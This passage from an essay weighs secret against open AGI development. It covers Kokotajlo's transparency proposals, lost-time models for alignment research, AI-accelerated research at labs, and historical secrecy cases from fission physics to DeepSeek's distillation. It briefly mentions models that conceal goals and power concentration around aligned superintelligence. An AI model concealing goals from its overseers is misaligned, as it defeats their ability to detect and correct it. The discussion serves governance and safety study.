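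Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though he does not explain how he reached that range. A headcount gives a figure within it, since 10,000 researchers are about 280 times as many as three dozen insiders. But the insiders would work full time and could see how the company had trained the model, while an outsider might spend only a few afternoons questioning it. The benefit depends less on the number of outsiders than on whether one of them finds a serious flaw that the insiders missed. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the same small group would still make the decisions, but after hearing from more people.

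Bostrom supported much of this in 2017. He thought it was plausibly good for both present and future generations if developers were open about their safety techniques and goals, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He worried more that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. Publishing internal benchmark scores is an example of this second kind of openness. Kokotajlo would publish them anyway, because he doubts that rivals could move much faster than they already do.

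Bostrom also distinguished a general rule requiring openness from one laboratory's decision to publish more. A rule might slow AI development, because companies have less reason to fund research that competitors can copy, or it might speed development up, because researchers at different companies would duplicate less work. If a single laboratory opens up voluntarily, the other companies keep most of their incentive to invest, so Bostrom thought progress would plausibly accelerate. He considered faster progress good in the short and medium term, mainly because of its economic benefits, but someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast would see it as a drawback. Kokotajlo's rules would mostly reveal results and safety arguments and leave methods private, so they would probably affect investment less than the full openness Bostrom had in mind.

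### Objections to openness

In a LessWrong comment on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a reader asked whether its proposals would speed up other US companies and open-weight projects. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from disclosure. Published scores and employees' comments could help them choose the right research and raise money. With access to a model, they could also train their own models on its answers (distillation). The reader thought the disagreement might be about how large the speed-up would be.

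Kokotajlo's essay deals mainly with foreign governments. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the downsides of openness, since China will already know most of what a company would disclose, and a safety case would not help China race faster. This does not address the worry that openness would help a smaller American company with no spies.

In the same thread, a commenter responded to that case by asking whether US companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, a closer race does less harm. The commenter also suggested that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because no credible source confirms it.

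The first reader found this partly persuasive but still saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would be bad for spending on safety. The reader also pointed out that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, and that asking for transparency might put the careful ones at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary promises, which a reckless company could decline to make.

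Another reader doubted that openness would spread power, arguing that power belongs to whoever chooses the goals of an aligned superintelligence, which by default means the leaders of the company that builds it. If those leaders inform the President honestly, power moves to the President, who could nationalise the project or manipulate it while appearing to respect democracy. If they tell everyone and try to set up a democratic process, the government could take that over too. Even if it didn't, the outcome might be close to random, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity.

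This objection exposes a gap in Kokotajlo's essay, which does not explain how power would stay dispersed. But he expects a secret project to inform the White House anyway. If he is right, secrecy gives the President the same power and keeps Congress, the courts and voters from knowing about it. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog questioned that expectation, arguing that a company might now prefer to hide its system from the administration, because officials who knew about it could threaten the company to get access. If a company would otherwise have hidden its system, going public could move power to the President.

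One LessWrong reader hoped that Sutskever's company would reach AGI first and, at the last minute, ignore White House orders and train the AGI to work for humanity. Everyone else would then depend on Sutskever's good intentions, and Kokotajlo no longer trusts even good people with that much power.

### The argument for gradual release

Sutskever's change of mind about SSI's plan for a single release suggests another drawback of secrecy, which is that it rules out gradual release. A developer that releases gradually stronger systems can see how each one fails with real users before it builds the next, and schools, courts and governments have time to adapt.

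OpenAI's strategy has relied on gradual release. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in the company's 2023 post on planning for AGI that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change" its plans. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes the passage, which gives three examples of harm: empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. One commenter took it to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop continuous deployment if things went badly. But Altman's sentence sets no threshold, so outsiders can't use it to tell when OpenAI ought to stop.

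Keeping a useful system private also hurts the people it could have helped. Bostrom mentions the estimated 1.2 million people who die in road accidents each year, which AI-driven vehicles might eventually reduce to a low number. He notes that the long-term case for openness may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to count the well-being of all future generations equally. People alive now lose a lot from a delay of several years, but if everyone who might ever live counts equally, the delay matters much less than a small change in the risk of extinction.

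Gradual release is most useful for finding failures that weaker systems already show. Users can report that a chatbot invents legal cases, but they are much less likely to notice a goal that a model conceals or a failure that appears only in more powerful models. Each release also gives rivals something to study. Kokotajlo's plan would reduce that problem by letting monitored researchers test an unreleased model. But most people would then only read about what the model could do, and Sutskever wants them to see it for themselves.

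## The case for not advancing capabilities even in private

Kokotajlo worries about what a secret team will do with a finished system. An older objection, which applies years before the system is finished, is that every advance towards AGI uses up time that alignment researchers need, even if nobody outside the team ever learns of it.

### Lost time

Some researchers say they can't do real alignment work until AI is more capable. Expert 3, the 80,000 Hours respondent who would permit private work on three conditions, thinks they are partly right, because some alignment work will be much easier with an AGI to study. But other obstacles are already predictable, will remain after AGI arrives, and need "serial time", which extra people can't shorten because each step depends on the result of the one before. Expert 3 therefore guesses that even a very private team is "burning time that we need".

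Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI and 10 years with one. Suppose also that somebody will use AGI to destroy everything 5 years after it is invented. Expert 3 concludes from this example that work on the problem must start now and that faster capabilities progress doesn't help.

The example gives a deadline if we assume that work adds up linearly, so that each year before AGI completes a twentieth of the work and each year after it a tenth. If AGI is *T* years away, the share of the work done in time is

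*T*/20 + 5/10

The sum reaches 1 when *T* is 10, so AGI must be at least ten years away for the whole problem to be solved. If capabilities researchers bring it forward to year 9, the sum is 0.95, and the remaining 5% of the problem would take half a year to solve with an AGI at hand. A team that brings AGI forward by a year would therefore have to lengthen the five-year period by six months to make up for it. Expert 4 mentions one way this might happen: fewer groups would be building AGI at the critical time if it came sooner.

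The linear assumption could be wrong in either direction. If no research before AGI turns out to be useful, the lost year makes no difference. But suppose half of the problem is theory that takes ten years with or without an AGI, and researchers must finish it before starting the other half. They would then spend the first year after AGI completing the theory, and the lost year would leave 10% of the problem unsolved.

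The result changes if the private system never affects when others reach AGI. Suppose the private team reaches AGI in year 9, everyone else still reaches it in year 10, and the catastrophe still comes in year 15. Alignment researchers with access to the private system get six years of faster work, so they complete 9/20 + 6/10 = 1.05 of the work needed and finish half a year before the catastrophe. This is a strong argument for private research, but it works only if the team lets people use the system for alignment and doesn't cause the catastrophe itself.

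Expert 3 doubts that a private team would have so little effect on the rest of the world, since it would probably leave hints before going quiet and might itself be the team that wrongly trusts its system. If it is that team, the five years start in year 9. The team might also spend its extra year on work that more people could have done later. Expert 3 also sees a cultural harm. Conscientious people send a useful message when they refuse to do capabilities work until alignment looks more promising, and those who join a capabilities team weaken that message.

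### Calls to stop

In 2023 Nate Soares publicly asked everyone who was pushing the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake to stop, and called such work "highly anti-social". He thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, so he was not asking for a permanent stop. He also exempted alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as a regrettable side effect. The exemption would cover some private teams, but it is hard to apply because almost any careful team can describe its capabilities work as a step towards alignment.

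Expert 9 is suspicious of such descriptions, and thinks that promising alignment work often has implications for capabilities but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment except by accident. The expert rejects two common reasons for going faster: that alignment is mainly an engineering problem that better models will help solve, and that safety-minded developers should reach AGI first. Expert 9 says people who act on these views are "being extremely irresponsible", and warns that some organisations that talk a lot about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities "privately or publicly".

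These are also the main reasons for starting a careful private project, so the charge applies directly to such projects. But Expert 9 mostly asserts the charge without arguing for it. It depends on the premise that alignment is unlikely to be ready before the first AGI, and somebody who expects experiments on stronger models to solve alignment would dispute that.

MIRI had previously kept its own research secret, but in 2023 it made its main policy aim an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from reckless groups. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, but had found that the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than expected. MIRI thought this plan very unlikely to succeed, but better than any other it knew of. Among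 other work, its Technical Governance Team studies how to make sure that dangerous AI development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement.

A halt would give everyone more time, whereas a team that declines to do capabilities research saves only the time its own work would have used up. Some people inside the companies now also want help slowing down. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a statement in which about 1,300 employees ask the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

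### How much one researcher adds

Most individual researchers may bring AGI only slightly closer. Expert 8 estimates that one more researcher adds one part in 6,000. If AGI is ten years away and everyone contributes equally, that person brings it about 15 hours closer. Companies spend billions of dollars on capabilities with or without that person. Expert 8 thinks a concerned researcher can easily do enough good to outweigh the harm of those 15 hours, by gaining influence in the field and learning subjects such as robustness and security, which may lead to important safety ideas.

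Expert 9 replies that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that the best researchers single-handedly account for a large amount of progress. Expert 9 gives no figures, but if 100 people produced half of all progress, each would bring a date ten years away forward by about 18 days. A team that sped up the whole field by a tenth would bring it forward by about eleven months, close to the lost year in Expert 3's example. Expert 8 limits the marginal argument to individuals. It may justify one person's decision to take a job, but it can't justify founding a secret laboratory in the hope of reaching the frontier.

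An average over the whole field is also a poor guide to the effect of private research, because private findings aren't shared across the field. A private researcher's effect depends on how much they speed up their own team and whether that team is likely to reach AGI first. An ordinary engineer at the leading laboratory might therefore have more effect than a famous professor.

Expert 10 agrees that one employee's effect on capabilities is usually small, and expects the benefits of working inside a laboratory to outweigh it. An employee can help the laboratory do better safety research and can influence its decisions. Expert 10 advises employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing their job well, because criticism from a high performer is more powerful, and to use the rest to question the laboratory's actions. Expert 10 also advises them not to depend on the job so much that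 they couldn't leave.

The company may change the views of employees who hoped to influence it. Expert 1 recommends laboratories as places to learn, but has found that their staff tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and puts this down largely to motivated reasoning and social conformity. Expert 4 would not be surprised if somebody joined a laboratory to learn, made friends there and came to dismiss AI risk without hearing a good argument for doing so. Expert 4 favours very senior roles for people who want to lobby from inside, and advises against junior ones. The problem could be worse in a secretive team, because employees can't discuss their doubts in detail with outsiders.

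### Judging the project

Expert 6 asks whether a project removes a bottleneck to AGI, whether it encourages others to spend more on large models, and whether it makes new alignment research possible. Another question is whether it makes models more useful without greatly improving their understanding of the world. Many researchers regard such understanding as a main source of misalignment risk.

Keeping a cheaper way to train large models secret may prevent it from leading others to spend more, but the method helps alignment only if the team uses the savings for alignment work. Training an existing model to follow instructions better looks much safer when judged by the same questions. Expert 6 advises against work on bottlenecks that has neither a clear benefit for alignment nor careful mitigation, even if it would help somebody's career. Strict secrecy might count as mitigation, so Expert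 6 could accept some private projects that Expert 3 would reject for using up time.

Expert 11 cares most about whether the first two to five laboratories to develop transformative AI can deal with one another and the public in good faith. They would need to trust one another enough to agree on norms and enforce them against smaller laboratories that might act rashly. Expert 11 thinks capabilities work at a large laboratory is justified if the employee contributes significantly to that trust. For example, the employee might honestly persuade one laboratory that another is 1% less likely to defect if it gets transformative AI first. A 0.1% reduction might be too small, while 10% would be more than enough. Expert 11 thinks people who can't judge whether they are increasing trust should stay out of capabilities research.

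Nobody can measure such small changes in trust, so the thresholds mainly show how Expert 11 would weigh them. The test is hard for secret projects to pass, because a laboratory has little reason to become less suspicious of a rival whose work it can't see, unless somebody it trusts can look inside. Expert 11 also thinks a researcher with an insight that would bring AGI six months closer should probably not reveal it, even to their employer.

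### When AI does the research

The respondents wrote when people did nearly all AI research, but AI now does a growing share. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

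More activity doesn't mean equally faster progress. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

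In September, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had ten business days to test the model before its release. Anthropic said external testing supported its conclusion.

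Six weeks later, METR gave a less reassuring estimate based on a much closer look. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks inside the company, with access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees using the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, and the gap between the two figures suggests that such self-reports greatly overstate the effect on overall progress.

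The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's statement in September. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

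Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Faster AI research strengthens the lost-time argument unless alignment research speeds up as well. In Expert 3's example, suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace, but AI makes capabilities research *c* times as fast and alignment research *a* times as fast. AGI then arrives in 10/*c* years, when alignment researchers have completed *a*/(2*c*) of the work. If both kinds of research double in speed, they have still done half the work by then, so no progress is lost. If only capabilities research doubles in speed, they have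 done a quarter, and another quarter remains undone even after the five years following AGI.

There is little evidence about how much AI speeds up alignment research. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will help with alignment but says it can't assume alignment will keep pace. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, though the share was about 12% for work driven by AI. Safety research may need less computing power, so these figures don't show how fast it is moving. METR's estimate of faster progress concerns well-specified tasks, and the slow conceptual problems that worry Expert 3 may be much harder to hand to an AI.

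Expert 8's marginal argument is now weaker at the leading laboratories. A better private model can help build the next one, so one researcher's improvement may have a growing effect. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any time in August, which gives its staff an advantage most conference authors lack.

Secrecy can also mislead alignment researchers about how long they have. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to claim that the pace of progress has hardly changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos, though one could still claim this from released models alone. A researcher outside the company who saw only public models might therefore start a ten-year project with five years left.

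Holding back one system may not give alignment research much more time. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A team that wanted to give alignment more time would also have to decide what to do with the freed computing power.

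## Whether private findings stay private

A team that works in private can still speed up its rivals if its findings get out. Findings can reach rivals through papers, demonstrations, conversation, theft, departing staff, a released model's answers, and even the team's silence. The harm depends on how soon the rivals would have made the same discovery on their own.

### Why a hint is enough

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) lists five examples of information that staff should presume hazardous. Three are code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff must not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used one to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because that would draw attention to the idea.

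Attention matters because the literature contains far more ideas than anyone can test at scale, and most of them fail. Suppose a rival could spend $100 million testing an idea that would be worth $500 million if it worked. If the rival thinks the chance of success is 10%, the test is worth $50 million on average, so the rival doesn't run it. A credible report that another laboratory has made the idea work might raise the estimate to 80% and the test's average value to $400 million. News that a respected laboratory is merely interested might raise the estimate to 30% and the value to $150 million, which is enough to justify the test even though the rival has learned nothing about how to make the idea work.

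A public demonstration has this effect on every laboratory at once. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), cite earlier research suggesting that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 sped up the spread of similar models, partly through publicity and partly by revealing how OpenAI had built it. They also think DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, which showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. ChatGPT, by contrast, mostly revealed that millions of people wanted to use such a system.

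Hackers can steal private findings from employees' discussions. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology and stole details of its design, but didn't reach the systems that held the models. A company can guard its model weights well and still lose ideas this way, because researchers have to discuss ideas to work on them.

### Conjecture's rules

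Conjecture expected its alignment research to produce some insights into capabilities, and wrote its policy to stop those from spreading. Under the policy, every project is secret, private or public. Only individuals named in an access document may know about a secret project, and the document also lists anything they may tell others. Members of a chosen group, such as the whole company or a friendly organisation, may know about a private project. Anyone may know about a public one.

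One person, the "infohazard coordinator", knows about every secret and private project. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, held this role, with three named successors. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing a request for secrecy. A secret project can become private only if the coordinator and everyone on the project agree. Before anyone publishes a private project, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

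The policy also covers ordinary conversation. If someone at a social event describes an idea close to a secret project, a Conjecture employee may listen but may not discuss the project, even if the two might never meet again. Under the policy, staff should share sensitive information by word of mouth where possible, remember that online documents keep deleted text in their editing history, and not brag to romantic partners. Anyone, including senior leaders, who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job.

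Conjecture designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks and left spying to a separate security policy. One reader of the published version pointed out that if everyone must agree before the restrictions on a secret are relaxed, relaxing them gets harder as more people learn it. Another worried that a coordinator who alone knew all the secrets would have nobody to discuss the company's strategy with.

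Conjecture justified the rules with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The chance falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% if each is 90% reliable. A company of 200 people who are each 99% reliable has about a 13% chance of keeping all its secrets. To have a 90% chance, it would need each person to be about 99.95% reliable.

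This calculation treats leaks as independent, but colleagues share a culture and go through the same crises, so they may keep secrets together or leak together. For 30 people who are each 99% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks could be anywhere from 70%, if no two of them would leak in the same circumstances, to 99%, if they would all leak in the same circumstances. For 200 people the range is zero to 99%, so the 13% figure is little more than an illustration.

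The figures also leave out time. Somebody with a 99% chance of keeping a secret for a month has only about a 30% chance of keeping it for ten years, if the monthly risk stays the same. In them, a careless remark also counts as much as a complete recipe. Keeping projects apart mainly limits how much each leak reveals. If three teams of ten each hold their own secret, the chance that all three secrets survive is still 74%, leaving aside the coordinator, but each leak reveals one project instead of three.

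### The fission papers

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise similar secrecy before the Second World War. He had realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, the process might repeat in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. After the discovery of uranium fission in December 1938, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. He says in his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed the idea had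 been dropped, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing and agreed to delay their own papers. At the end of March his group cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and the American groups that Szilard's circle approached promised to cooperate.

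Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to those who didn't. His team also mistakenly thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported that a group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. The group had seen only delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. The US government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the journal Physical Review. Weart's version is more convincing because it relies on the cables.

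On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to write to their governments, and official research programmes followed. Szilard's plan failed because it needed every capable laboratory to take part and one refused.

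The Americans did better in 1940. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded him to withhold the result. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A secret like this can give a long lead because rivals who have made a mistake don't know there is anything left to discover.

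Other secrets nearly came out through people who didn't know they were secret. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But on 15 June two Berkeley physicists published the first and most essential step of the same process. They hadn't seen its connection with fission, and nobody could have warned them without telling more people the secret.

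The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart writes that he found a way to carry it out around the start of June. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Wasil and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI laboratories, which would store time-stamped findings in private repositories.

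### What silence reveals

The committee kept so much research out of journals that outsiders noticed. TIME reported the voluntary censorship and noted that Physical Review now appeared once a month instead of twice because there was so little new, non-secret research. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, noticed that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, and inferred that they had secret programmes. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. Stalin authorised a Soviet project that year.

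It is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941. He could infer from the missing papers that other countries took the bomb seriously, but he could learn nothing from them about carbon or plutonium. That inference is still useful to a state that would otherwise have spent its wartime resources elsewhere, even if it has to work out the physics itself.

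Removing something already published can also attract attention. The first version of the Smyth Report mentioned that the by-products of fission had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. Officials deleted the sentence from a later edition, but it appeared word for word in the Russian translation. An American who compared the texts concluded that somebody on the Soviet side had studied the report closely.

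An AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on one subject would give a similar hint. It could avoid this by keeping quiet about everything from the start, or by continuing to publish dull papers on the sensitive subject. Most leading laboratories now say little about their best models, so one more silence is harder to notice than it was in 1940.

### Secrets that others rediscovered

Even if nothing leaks, somebody else may make the same discovery. Two cases from cryptography show how much the delay can vary.

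In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people might be able to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method for agreeing on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found their version of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead lasted about six years for the idea and two to four years for the methods, with no known leak.

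IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept differential cryptanalysis secret for much longer. This method attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the results differ, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, and they made the cipher resistant to it. After talking to the NSA, which already knew of the attack, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, about sixteen years later. Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, confirmed the history in 1994.

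The second secret survived even though the cipher had been public since the 1970s. Anyone could examine the features that protected the cipher, but few people outside government knew enough to see what they were for. Public-key cryptography was a more visible goal, and researchers could recognise a solution when they found one.

AI is closer to public-key cryptography in this respect. Many well-funded groups are looking for ways to train better models more cheaply, and they can quickly check on a benchmark whether they have found one. A strange theoretical insight that nobody else is looking for might stay secret for longer. The historical cases are also a biased sample, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

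### How fast industry learns

Ordinary companies usually learn about their rivals' work much sooner than this. The economist Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms for his 1985 paper *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how the product or process worked within about a year.

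A company can know about a rival's product without being able to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reviews an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legally imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing it and cost about 65% as much. The results varied widely, and for about half the products the time ratio was either below 40% or above 100%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had practical know-how that rivals couldn't easily get. Patents gave limited protection, since rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

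Together, these averages suggest why hiding a project's existence can matter as much as hiding its results. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and a rival needs 70% of that time, or about 25 months, to imitate it. If the rival starts only when the product appears, the innovator leads by 25 months. If the rival hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once, it finishes about four months after the innovator. In practice, that four-month gap would probably be longer, because a rival who knows only that a project exists has less to copy.

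*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006) finds longer delays by measuring how long it takes for one firm's publications to cite another's. The most common delay is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a researcher may use an idea long before publishing anything that cites it. Mansfield's survey is more relevant to a secret AI team, although it covers industries whose products changed much more slowly than AI does.

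### How others matched o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model, on 12 September 2024. The model was trained to work through a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI revealed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever leads to good ones. The company's charts showed o1 improving with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

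The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Google followed with an experimental one in December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published both the weights and a paper explaining the method, so other developers now had much more than a hint to work from. Within days a group at Berkeley reported reproducing a small part of the effect, on a number game, for about $30.

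OpenAI's announcement showed rivals which direction was worth funding, but DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. The algorithm appeared in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. DeepSeek might have reached a similar result without OpenAI, though perhaps later.

The four months also understate OpenAI's lead. News reports in November 2023 described an internal OpenAI project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems. If that was an early version of the same work, OpenAI was about fourteen months ahead of R1, and it kept most of that lead by not releasing anything. The reports gave rivals a hint, but a rumour with few details was presumably less persuasive than a model they could test.

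### Learning from a model's answers

Rivals can learn from a released model's behaviour even if its weights stay secret, mainly through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

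These accusations come from competitors with an interest in tighter rules, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the imitators gained. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train the base model behind R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that some web pages in its training data contained many of them. If so, a popular model's abilities can spread to rival models without anyone planning it, because users post its answers online.

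Distillation can transfer a model's skills without transferring the knowledge of how to produce them, so the imitator still has to work out how to build the next model. OpenAI made this kind of copying harder by hiding o1's reasoning. The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described relied largely on checking whether answers were correct, which doesn't require a model to copy. Outsiders can't distill a system that is never released. This is probably a private project's greatest practical advantage over a company that sells access to its models but publishes nothing.

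### What the open-weight lag measures

Researchers often estimate how quickly AI knowledge spreads by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months on its capabilities index. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to eight months, using outside data. The estimates differ because the measured lag depends on which tests are used and what counts as a match. An open-weight model can also do better on a public benchmark than in ordinary use, which would make the lag look too short.

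Neither figure shows how fast secrets leak. A rival can match a system through its own research or with the help of leaks, hints and copied answers. If it pursues both, the observed lag is the time the faster route takes. A four-month lag could mean that leaks shortened the leader's advantage by 20 months, if the rival would otherwise have needed two years, or by only one month, if it would have needed five.

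Keeping a finding secret gains little if rivals are about to discover it anyway. In 1939 and 1940, Szilard, the French team, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups concluded, without publishing it, that a reactor would work if somebody found a suitable material to slow the neutrons. Secrecy about that conclusion gained very little. Only the Americans knew that carbon was suitable, and keeping that secret may have gained a great deal.

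The lag also doesn't capture a private team's full lead, because it is measured from the release of a closed model, and the team could have had the system for months by then. And it covers only released open-weight models, although the most important rival may be another closed laboratory, whose progress outsiders can't see.

### Limits on publishing

The laboratories have responded by publishing less. Google, whose transformer paper had greatly helped its competitors, decided in early 2023 to share AI research papers only after it had turned the work into products. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the size, training data and computing power of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Around the same time Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

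Current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that by April 2025 the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They said review had also become stricter, and researchers had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

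A six-month embargo is about as long as the lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones, so competitors may already have found something similar by the time a paper appears. The researchers still get credit, and their rivals learn little from the paper. But if nobody else is close to making the discovery, six months is a short delay, and a team worried about catastrophe would have to keep it secret for much longer.

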